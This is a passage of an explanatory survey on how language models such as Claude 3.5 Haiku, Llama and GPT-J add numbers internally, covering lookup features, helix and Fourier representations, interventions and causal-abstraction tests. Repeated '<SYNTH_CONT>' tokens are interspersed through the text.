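| 105 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With an estimate of 92, the highest total goes to 95, the nearest number that ends in 5. With an estimate of 89, the nearest is 85, which is 10 below the true sum of 95. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

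Haiku's rough estimate has to draw on more than the tens digits. From those digits alone, the model could tell only that thirty-something plus fifty-something lies between 80 and 98, a range that includes both 85 and 95. The column method chooses between them by carrying, but Haiku has to choose using the estimate. A feature for "near 36" supplies some of the finer information it needs.

### Disturbing one route at a time

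To check the graph against the real model, Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues reversed one group of features at a time, setting each feature to the negative of its usual activity. When they reversed the features for the final 6 of 36, activity fell along the whole last-digit route, from the lookup feature for 6 and 9 to the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The rough-size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence.

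The idea that the model replaced the missing digit by adding the remaining one to itself explains only one of the two wrong answers. Adding the 9 of 59 to itself would give the final 8, but when the final 9 was reversed, adding 6 to itself would have given 92, and the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the particular digits. Both wrong answers stayed in the nineties, as one would expect if a separate route supplies the rough size.

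Reversing the features for the rough size of either number had the opposite effect, weakening the rough-size lookup and sum features without affecting the last-digit route. When the researchers reversed a later feature, the lookup for 6 and 9, the model spread its probability over a range of about five answers. Reversing the features for a sum ending in 95 produced a wider range. This is roughly how a model would behave if it had a fair estimate of the size but no reliable last digit.

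The set-up of these experiments almost guarantees some of their agreement with the graph. With attention fixed, a change to one feature is nearly certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next, and the researchers usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the greatest effect. The changes in the model's answer are better evidence, because the set-up does not guarantee them.

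### Connections that hold for other sums

A graph for 36 + 59 might describe a route that the model uses for few other sums. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also examined the fixed weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. These weights are usually hard to interpret because millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs have strong weights between them but are never active together. When the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most of the remaining connections made sense given the operand plots.

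The pattern was a more general version of the one for 36 + 59. Features for the operands feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum. Sum features that promote numbers ending in 5, for example, receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. For the 18-layer model, the researchers published a map of 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit sums.

Ameisen and colleagues see their results as largely confirming those of Nikankin and colleagues. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers, and many features push directly towards answers that fit a simple pattern. In their words, the models use "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". But they propose calling this a graph of heuristics instead of a bag, because the simple ones feed the more complex ones. This weakens one argument against an algorithm,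 that the heuristics are independent and combine in no particular order. In Haiku, at least, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 has to fire before the feature for "ends in 5" can.

### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at ordinary text on which the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active, much of which contains no plus sign. One sample is a table of the start and end times of astronomical observations. The previous observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ended at minute 45. In a table of business costs, the entries rise by about $9,000 a row, and the thousands go from 26 to 35.

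The best example is an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal publishes one volume a year and its first appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. To predict the year, the model in effect has to add 36 and 59. The graph for this citation contains five features that the researchers recognised from their graphs of plain sums, and features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

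This goes further than Naganna and colleagues' finding that some late neurons serve symbols, code and word problems alike, since those were all explicit calculations. Nobody asks the model to add when it completes a citation, but the task needs a part that supplies a 5 whenever the model adds a 6 and a 9. The texts in which the feature fires have little in common except that a sum gives the right continuation, which is some reason to describe the feature in terms of addition.

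The model can also use such a result without printing it. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the output towards 9, but they also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, shift the output towards 27.

The researchers report an intervention on only one of the three texts without a plus sign, the citation, and they do not say how often the feature fires when there is nothing to add. They also do not explain how the model detects that a citation calls for addition and finds the right numbers. The feature generalises across kinds of text, which is different from generalising across sizes of number, and it handles the same pair of digits in each of these examples.

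### How far to trust the graph

All of these graphs describe the substitute model, an imperfect copy of the real one. In the largest version for Haiku, the normalised error in reproducing the real MLP outputs is 21.7 per cent. For the 18-layer model, the researchers ran the substitute without error nodes on a varied set of texts where the real model's prediction was correct but not too confident. The two models agreed on the most likely next token only half of the time. Error nodes are constructed to make the outputs match exactly on any given prompt, so this match is no evidence that the mechanism is right. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a route cannot be traced back past them.

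Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows that information about the 6 and the 9 reaches the equals sign, but not why the attention heads moved it there. This omission is minor for a bare sum but serious for the *Polymer* citation, where finding the right numbers is a large part of the task.

The substitute may also produce the right outputs by a different method from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside the 18-layer model and its substitute and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but they became less alike over further layers. The researchers add that even a substitute with no error on its training text might compute a different function from the real model. The two could agree on everything that anyone has checked and differ elsewhere, as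 plus and quus do. The graph alone is therefore weak support for any claim about sums outside the tested range.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes, so there is also a selection effect. Addition is among the better supported of these successes, because the operand plots cover every two-digit sum and the interventions changed the real model's answers.

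Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* suggests how a substitute can mislead, using a simpler task. It applies the method to GPT-2 Small, an early and much smaller language model, on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons in this model that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire found readable features, including some for large numbers and some for odd and even numbers. But one of the most influential features promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Goodfire built its graph from one sentence, while the earlier study combined many, which may explain part of the difference. Still, features can be easy to read yet divide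 up a computation differently from the model's own neurons.

### Looking for the same parts in Llama's neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, with no trained features or error nodes. In one case study, they repeat the addition work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again with all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each sum, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the logits of the model's top five tokens, using a simplified version of the model that still holds attention patterns fixed.

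Arora and colleagues then measured how well a neuron's contribution separates sums with a given last digit from the rest. For sums ending in 7, the measure is the probability that the neuron's contribution is higher for a randomly chosen sum ending in 7 than for a randomly chosen sum that does not. A neuron unrelated to the digit would score 0.5, one that separates the sums perfectly would score 1, and one that reliably does the reverse would score 0. For every last digit from 0 to 9, they found at least one neuron that scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best neurons for sums ending in 1, 2, 5 and 7 all scored above 0.99, and their plots show clean diagonal lines.

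Many neurons also scored high for the tens digit, up to 0.965 when that digit was 4, but their plots were noisier. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may respond to the approximate size of the sum instead of computing the tens digit. If so, Llama has counterparts to both of Haiku's sum features, "near 92" and "ends in 5".

Some of these neurons seem to have other uses. An automatic system had already described Llama's neurons based on the texts that activate them. It described one of the best neurons for sums ending in 7 as responding to years that end in 7, in passages about US presidents or historical timelines. Its description of a neuron for sums with a 6 in the tens place mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for most of the 1960s.

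The study tested only for properties of the sum, so it does not show whether Llama has lookup features for pairs of digits. The argument that such features are necessary may not apply to Llama, because it assumes that a unit adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. A neuron in Llama multiplies two such totals, so it can detect some patterns that a single total cannot.

To check their method, Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track the remainder of the sum on division by other numbers from 2 to 9. They expected to find few, and for 3, 7 and 9 every neuron scored close to chance. The exceptions were one neuron that separates odd sums from even ones and one in the final layer that responds to whether the sum is divisible by 5. Both properties depend only on the last digit, because 2 and 5 divide 10.

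## Whether periodic number features amount to one algorithm

The Llama neurons that Arora and colleagues studied track remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. The same remainders appear in many language models' representations of numbers. Some researchers argue that the remainders are part of a single geometric method of addition. If these researchers are right, the bag of heuristics is what this method looks like when examined one neuron at a time. Their work is the strongest evidence that these models have one procedure for adding.

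### Adding numbers by adding angles

A Fourier feature represents a number by its position on a circle of fixed period. For period T, the number n sits at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

On a circle of period 10, like a clock face with ten hours, each whole number is 36 degrees further round than the one before. The numbers 5, 15 and 95 share a position, so the circle represents only n modulo 10, the remainder when n is divided by 10.

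To add two numbers modulo T, it is enough to add their angles:

2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T

On a circle of period 10, 36 has the same position as 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 has the same position as 9, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. Unlike Haiku's lookup table, a mechanism that adds angles needs no separate entry for 6 and 9, and it gets the last digit right for every pair.

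A network stores the coordinates of these points and not the angles themselves, so it needs a way to get from the coordinates of two numbers to those of their sum. Trigonometry supplies one. If α and β are the two angles, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Both formulas multiply a quantity computed from the first number by one computed from the second. Weighted sums alone cannot do this, so the non-linear part of an MLP would have to do the multiplication or use a substitute for it.

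A circle of period 100 could separate all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. A circle of period 2 puts 95 on the opposite side from both. A model with several circles can therefore use those with small periods to correct errors on those with large periods, much as Haiku uses the last digit to correct a rough estimate of size.

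A similar scheme in computer engineering is called a residue number system. It represents each number by its remainders when divided by several fixed numbers, and it adds each remainder separately, with no carrying between them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* makes this comparison but notes that no two of the fixed numbers in a true residue system share a common factor, whereas 10 shares factors with 2 and 5. A computer that worked this way would be running an addition algorithm, so the fact that a language model does several partial calculations in parallel is not evidence that it lacks one.

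### The Clock and the Pizza

This account of addition first came from small networks trained only on modular addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) trace it to a 2022 finding that one-layer transformers generalise on this task when they learn to represent numbers on circles. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how such a network could combine the angles. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock and reported that another method, the Pizza, better explained some of the transformers they studied. In a Pizza network, the MLP converts a wave that depends on half the angle of the sum into one that depends on the whole angle.

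Researchers can also withhold some sums from a small network's training altogether, which is hard to do with a large language model. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Some problems contained plain numbers, while others contained letters whose values the network had to find earlier in the text. They withheld about 30 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, in every form a pair could take. The trained network added 99.4 per cent of the withheld pairs correctly. The inputs to its MLP neurons almost exactly matched the sums of cosines that a Fourier method predicts, and the same MLP did the adding whether the problem contained numbers or letters.

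A network that had only stored answers could not have solved pairs it had never seen. But this network was trained on most of the other pairs, and versions trained on less than about a quarter of all pairs did not generalise fully. It also had no other task to learn. A pretrained language model learns arithmetic from examples scattered through ordinary text, where there is much less pressure to find a general method.

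### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in three pretrained models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98 per cent of the sums right, respectively. The two older models did much better than in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used numbers up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark also added instructions to the prompt, which improved the results.

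They found that each model represents a number on several circles and also along a straight line, so that larger numbers lie further along it. A circle and a line together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each full turn leads to the same position one floor up. Their formula for the residual stream vector at the token for a is

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

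The nine entries in brackets give the position on the line and on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of fitted weights that converts these nine entries into the model's vector, which has thousands of entries. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out when the researchers analysed GPT-J's vectors. They chose 100 partly because it also had a strong signal and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

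A formula with this many fitted weights may describe the vectors well without capturing what the model uses. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran sums such as 21 + 59 but replaced the vector for 21 with the formula's version of the vector for 36. They then measured how much this raised the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59. In GPT-J, at the layer with the greatest effect, substituting the real vector raised the new answer's logit by 8.34 on average, and substituting the helix version raised it by 7.21. A general statistical summary of the vectors, also with nine components, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09.

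Two further checks make it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still worked on the rest, and one fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect. But the helix does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers, since it did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0 for x.

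Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model adds numbers on circles, even though it also represents them on a line, because the line is too imprecise. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an R² of 0.997 (1 is a perfect fit). For sums below 100, adding positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

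### The missing step in the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, using the Clock algorithm in four stages. It represents each number as a helix at that number's token. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then turn them into a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

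The evidence for the overall sequence is good. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b captured the causal effect of the vector at the last position better than a statistical summary with 27 components. The researchers also fitted cosine waves in a, b and a + b to the inputs of the most important 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with these waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real ones. Neurons up to layer 18 depended mainly on a and b separately, and later ones mainly on a + b.

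GPT-J's mistakes are also evidence for periodic features. More than 70 per cent of the wrong numbers it gives are off by exactly 10. These errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that answers that are 10 too low don't come from failing to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the fault lies in the final stage. The neurons there tend to promote answers at regular intervals, most often 10, so 85 and 105 receive strong support along with the correct answer, 95. But any method that works out the last digit separately would tend to produce the same errors.

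The researchers could not isolate the calculation that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use to produce the helix for a + b, though they suspect it involves trigonometric identities like the ones above. This is a serious gap because GPT-J would have to do the addition at this step. A network that looked up the position for each pair of last digits in a table could start from the same two helices and end with the same third one.

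The helix for a + b also had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use the Clock as one of several methods. They suggest the multiplication inside its MLP neurons may be responsible.

### Periodic features that do no arithmetic

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found number features with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and several models that are not transformers. It also found them in GloVe and FastText, older systems that give each word a single fixed vector. The same periods appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write numbers like 20 and 50 more often than their neighbours. Finding these periods in all these systems therefore does not show that the systems handle numbers in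 the same way.

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike at period T in the number vectors is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read a number's remainder after division by T. The spike appears if the average vectors for different remainders differ. A probe can read the remainder from a single vector only if the vectors for each remainder also stay close enough to their average.

The proof uses an artificial example that is easy to work through for odd and even numbers. Each number gets a vector with a single entry, r + Bm, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and m is half the number, rounded down. If B is 0.001, the even numbers up to 999 lie between 0 and 0.5 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.5, so a single threshold separates them. If B is 10, the sequence begins 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21, and no single threshold separates odd from even. In both cases the average for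 odd numbers is exactly 1 above the average for even numbers, so the spike is equally strong.

Trained networks can also have a periodic signal without a probe being able to read the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10, but a probe read the last digit from its vectors no better than chance. For the transformer, the probe's accuracy was 85 per cent of the way from chance to perfect. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs, a new transformer still developed the spikes, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

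They also trained transformers only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the model reads in groups of three, the networks reliably developed features with periods 2, 5 and 10. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000 (plus any carry), so the task requires modular arithmetic. Sums up to 999, where every number is one token, don't require it, and what the networks learned from them varied with the training method and the random starting point, while the probes stayed near chance. Networks that learned to add in base 15 developed features with periods 3, 5 and 15 instead.

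The periods therefore reflect how people write numbers and how a model splits them into tokens. Finding periodic features in a model does not show that the model uses them to add, let alone that it adds in the same way as every other model that has them. Researchers have to test that by intervening on the features and checking whether the answers change as expected.

### One addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

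Feucht and colleagues made such interventions in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about dates and times as well as plain sums. They asked, for example, which month is six months after August and what time is four hours after 18:00. To answer the first question, Llama seems to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months on a circle of 12 and the weekdays on a circle of 7, which suggested that Llama would instead move six places round the circle of months.

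Llama answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55 per cent of them when it fell in a later one. This gap is a first clue that Llama may not simply be moving round a circle, which should be equally easy in both cases because a circle has no beginning or end.

To find where the model adds, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. The test is whether copying only that part of the vector from one run to another changes the answer as expected. In the date and time questions, they could change the starting point and the number of steps separately just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, this no longer worked well, but they could replace the result. Layer 18 stood out in separate searches for months,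 weekdays, hours and plain sums.

They then copied this part of the vector between tasks. When they copied it from "six months after August" into a plain sum, Llama tended to answer 14, whatever the sum was, and never answered with a month. Two questions with the answer September, one with a sum of 9 and the other with a sum of 21, produced different numbers. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February. Even when Llama answered a month question wrongly, copying often produced the right sum. For questions like "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30, it did so 63 per cent of the time.

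Naganna and colleagues had shown that symbols, code and word problems share late neurons, but their transfers might have copied only a finished answer. Here the copied information was an intermediate number that appears in neither the month question nor its answer, which is much better evidence of a shared addition step.

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18's MLP that write to the directions carrying the result of a plain sum. They found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the total. The table gives Llama's accuracy, in per cent, when they set these neurons to zero and when they set all the others in that MLP to zero. For dates and times, it covers questions that go forward by at most one full cycle.

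| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The researchers chose 28 neurons that write to the place where the sum appears, so it is not surprising that accuracy fell without them. The small effect of the other neurons, which make up more than 99 per cent of the layer's MLP, is more striking. All 28 chosen neurons are periodic, although the researchers did not select them for that. They form separate groups that fire at intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period.

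### How 18 + 4 becomes 22

For the question "four hours after 18:00", each circle has its own small problem to solve. The table shows the ideal angles.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Sum of angles, less full turns | Remainder of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22 |

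The circle of period 20 leaves 2, 22, 42, 62 and so on as possible answers, and the circle of period 50 leaves 22, 72, 122 and so on. Below 100, only 22 is on both lists. The smaller circles are not needed in principle, but they help separate the right answer from nearby numbers. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons of period 2, Llama gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right one.

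Each of these angles comes from many neurons combined. A single neuron's fixed output vector pushes in one direction on its circle, with varying strength. When the researchers plotted the pushes from all the neurons of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for 18 + 4, the combined push on each circle pointed towards the correct remainder. For the neurons of period 5, they also varied the starting time while keeping the number of hours fixed, and the combined push turned round the circle roughly in step with the sum.

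Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two totals. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons draw one total mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. The trigonometric formulas use products of this kind, so Llama has a plausible way to carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. However, Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons follow those formulas exactly, and in plain sums all 28 neurons draw on both numbers for both totals.

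Attempts to control the model through its circles were only partly successful. The researchers changed Llama's position on the circles in the middle of a question to see whether it would give the answer to a different sum. On average it did, but only after they made the signal ten times stronger than it naturally is. Results varied between questions. The intervention worked well on "seven months after January" but mostly failed on "three months after January". Goodfire, whose researchers took part in the study, describes its account as "compelling, but incomplete".

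The account has other gaps. When only the 28 neurons were active in layer 18's MLP, most of Llama's errors on plain sums involved two large numbers, so the researchers have probably missed some neurons with longer periods. The circles they found represent 14 and 114 identically, because every period divides 100. When they copied 14 from a month question into a plain sum, Llama sometimes answered 114. Something else, perhaps an estimate of size, must normally determine the hundreds digit. It is also puzzling that Llama seemed to count Monday as 5 in one experiment, while another worked best with Saturday as 0. The study covers only one model, so it does not show that others add months this way.

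### One neuron under two descriptions

Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 17 of Llama3-8B that responds to a remainder of 2 on division by 5, and they counted it as a heuristic. Feucht and colleagues found a neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that has two totals, and they counted it as part of a Fourier mechanism. One total responds when the starting time is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. These may be different discoveries, or the two teams may have described the same kind of thing in different terms.

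For neurons that respond to remainders, the heuristic and Fourier descriptions may well be equivalent. Suppose a model had a rule for every remainder on division by 5, and each rule promoted the right answers with the right strength. Together, the rules would pick out the correct position on a circle of period 5, as the Fourier description requires. The descriptions differ only if the rules are patchy, with several for some remainders and none for others, or if their strengths are unsuitable. Separately learned shortcuts could easily be patchy, whereas a mechanism that adds angles should work the same way for every remainder.

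Rules and waves also differ in the neuron response they describe. A rule for a remainder of 2 after division by 5 is either satisfied or not, whereas a cosine wave that peaks there takes the value 1 at a remainder of 2, about 0.31 at 1 and 3, and about −0.81 at 0 and 4. Nikankin and colleagues' matching test could not distinguish the two because it used only the problems on which a neuron is most active. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit waves to the whole range of activity in GPT-J, and their partial success suggests that many of its neurons respond by degrees.

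A lookup table for remainders on division by 5 needs an entry for each of 25 pairs of remainders. Feucht and colleagues found only six neurons of period 5 in layer 18, and 28 neurons in total. So few neurons make a separate neuron for each pair unlikely, although earlier layers may have done part of the computation.

A more decisive experiment would move a model's position on every circle by the angle that corresponds to adding 1. If the circles form one mechanism, every answer should go up by 1, whatever the original sum. Feucht and colleagues' interventions come close to this. Their uneven results at ten times the natural strength are the best reason to doubt that the circles are the whole mechanism.

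Some heuristic neurons do not belong to these circles. A neuron that fires for sums from 240 to 270, but not for those from 140 to 170, cannot be following a wave with a period of 100 or less. A neuron for differences divisible by 8 does not fit any of the six periods either. But these neurons are in layers 29 and 31 of Llama3-8B, long after Llama-3.1-8B combines the two numbers. They could be converting a sum computed in an earlier layer into logits, as the later MLPs do in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J. If so, and if the two versions of Llama work alike, most of the heuristics would only turn the answer into output, and a much smaller and more orderly part of the model would do the addition.

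### A standard for implementing an algorithm

Correct outputs are not enough to determine which algorithm a model uses, so researchers have adopted a stricter standard called causal abstraction. They write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables connected by rules, and pair each variable with part of the network. They then change both a variable and its paired part, and check that the outputs of the algorithm and the network still match.

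In symbols, let N be the network and A the algorithm, and let F be the part of the network that the researchers pair with the variable V. Take any two inputs, o and c. The network runs on o, but with F set to the value it has on c. The algorithm also runs on o, with V set to its value on c. A is a causal abstraction of N if, for every such pair of inputs,

N[F ← N(c)](o) = A[V ← A(c)](o)

The share of pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

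The month questions show why this is stricter than comparing outputs. An algorithm that adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a month gives the same answers as one that moves round a circle of months. Only the first has a variable that distinguishes a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, both of which give September. Llama's state in layer 18 carried this difference into plain sums, so the experiment counts against the circle of months.

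By the same standard, the evidence is weaker for plain addition than for dates and times. For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues could change the starting day, the number of days and the result, each with over 98 per cent accuracy. For plain sums, accuracy was 96.6 per cent for the result but only 62 and 64 per cent for the two numbers. The researchers suggest that Llama has already partly merged the numbers by this point. These scores also concern only whole numbers and results. Any method of adding in layer 18 would produce them, so they don't show that Llama adds by angles. The evidence for the circles comes from the neurons and from the interventions that needed such a strong signal.

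### When more than one algorithm passes

Even a perfect score may not identify a single algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

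Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly under interventions, each in more than one part of the network. When the researchers started from circuits instead, they found many that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. So a high faithfulness score, like the 0.97 for addition in Llama3-8B, does not rule out a different circuit that scores equally well.

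It is unclear how far this carries over to addition in a language model. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few interventions could tell two algorithms apart. Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 possible inputs, and a rival algorithm would have to pass intervention tests on pairs drawn from all of them. But a large model also has far more parts that could match a rival algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem. To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any neural network can count as an implementation of any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.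 Roughly, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. Given a vector that only records 36 and 59, the map could add them, making it look as if the network had computed 95.

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Feucht and colleagues used linear maps that picked out at most 16 directions from a vector with 4,096 entries. Their results also carried over between tasks, since they steered answers about months using directions from probes trained only on plain sums. A map that did the adding itself would not be expected to work on months, so that trivial explanation is unlikely in their case. The dilemma remains, because allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and would miss an algorithm stored in some other form. Sutter and colleagues accept that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, but they object that without the linear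 one, there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets researchers predict or change a network's behaviour. People who want explanations to provide understanding may require stricter criteria or agreement between several independent kinds of evidence. The addition mechanism in Llama meets the standard of agreement fairly well, since the copying experiments, the firing patterns and the ablations all point to the same layer.

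Méloux and colleagues also say that two explanations conflict only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way. The heuristic labels sort neurons one at a time, while the circles describe what groups of neurons do together, so both could be true of the same model. But adding angles and looking up pairs of digits in a table are competing explanations of the same step. The small number of neurons in Llama makes angle addition more likely there, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments on GPT-J do not show which method that model uses.

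## Which sums the mechanism covers and how it fails outside them

Most of the evidence on whether Llama adds by angles, by rules or by looking up pairs of digits comes from sums of small numbers. Nikankin and colleagues stopped at 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark, Feucht and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues all stopped at 99 or 100. People ask language models to add much larger numbers, so it matters whether the findings hold for those too.

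### Tested sums, single-token sums and reliable sums

A sum can fall outside a mechanism's coverage in three ways. It may be larger than any sum researchers tested the circuit on, it may contain a number that the model has to split into several tokens, or the model may tend to get it wrong. In Llama 3, these three limits differ from one another.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristic neurons on numbers up to 300, and so on sums up to 600. They chose this limit for efficiency, not because of anything about the model. In the single-token range, the numbers and the answer can each go up to 999. That range contains 500,500 ordered pairs of whole numbers, and the tested range includes 90,601 of them, or about 18 per cent. For Llama, 436 + 289 = 725 is the same kind of task as 136 + 289 = 425, with four tokens to read and one to write, but only the second sum is in the tested range. It would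 be odd if a different mechanism took over at 301. Still, a neuron that fires for sums from 240 to 270 doesn't help with 725, so larger answers need other range neurons, which Nikankin and colleagues did not look for.

The range in which the model adds reliably has no clear boundary. Llama3-8B gets 97 per cent of additions in the tested range right and about 2,700 pairs wrong. The circuit experiments left out the sums it gets wrong, so nobody has shown how the model arrives at those answers.

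A model with high average accuracy can also make its first error on a small problem. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) calls the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes its zero-error horizon. If there are 100 problems up to size 10, a model with 99 per cent accuracy will probably get at least one wrong, which would put its horizon below 10. The studies of Llama 3 report average accuracy but not this horizon. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku got every two-digit sum right in the one prompt format they checked, so its horizon for addition in that format is at least 99.

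### Accuracy by operation and by size of number

Nikankin and colleagues give each model's accuracy, in per cent, for numbers from 0 to 300:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

The columns differ in difficulty. Every answer had to fit in one token, so for the Llama models at least one number in each multiplication is 31 or less. Division means whole-number division, and the answer is 0 in half of the problems, which explains how the two older models can seem to divide better than they add.

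The researchers do not break these figures down by size of number, but other studies allow a rough comparison. Llama-3.1-8B got 98 per cent of sums up to 99 right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, and 94.6 per cent of nearly the same sums right in Feucht and colleagues' tests. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann report in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that Llama3-8B got 99 or 100 per cent right on each of five sets of 100 three-digit sums. So accuracy shows no sign of falling as numbers grow within the single-token range, and the wording of the prompt seems to matter more than the size of the numbers.

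### Digit groups and the missing carry

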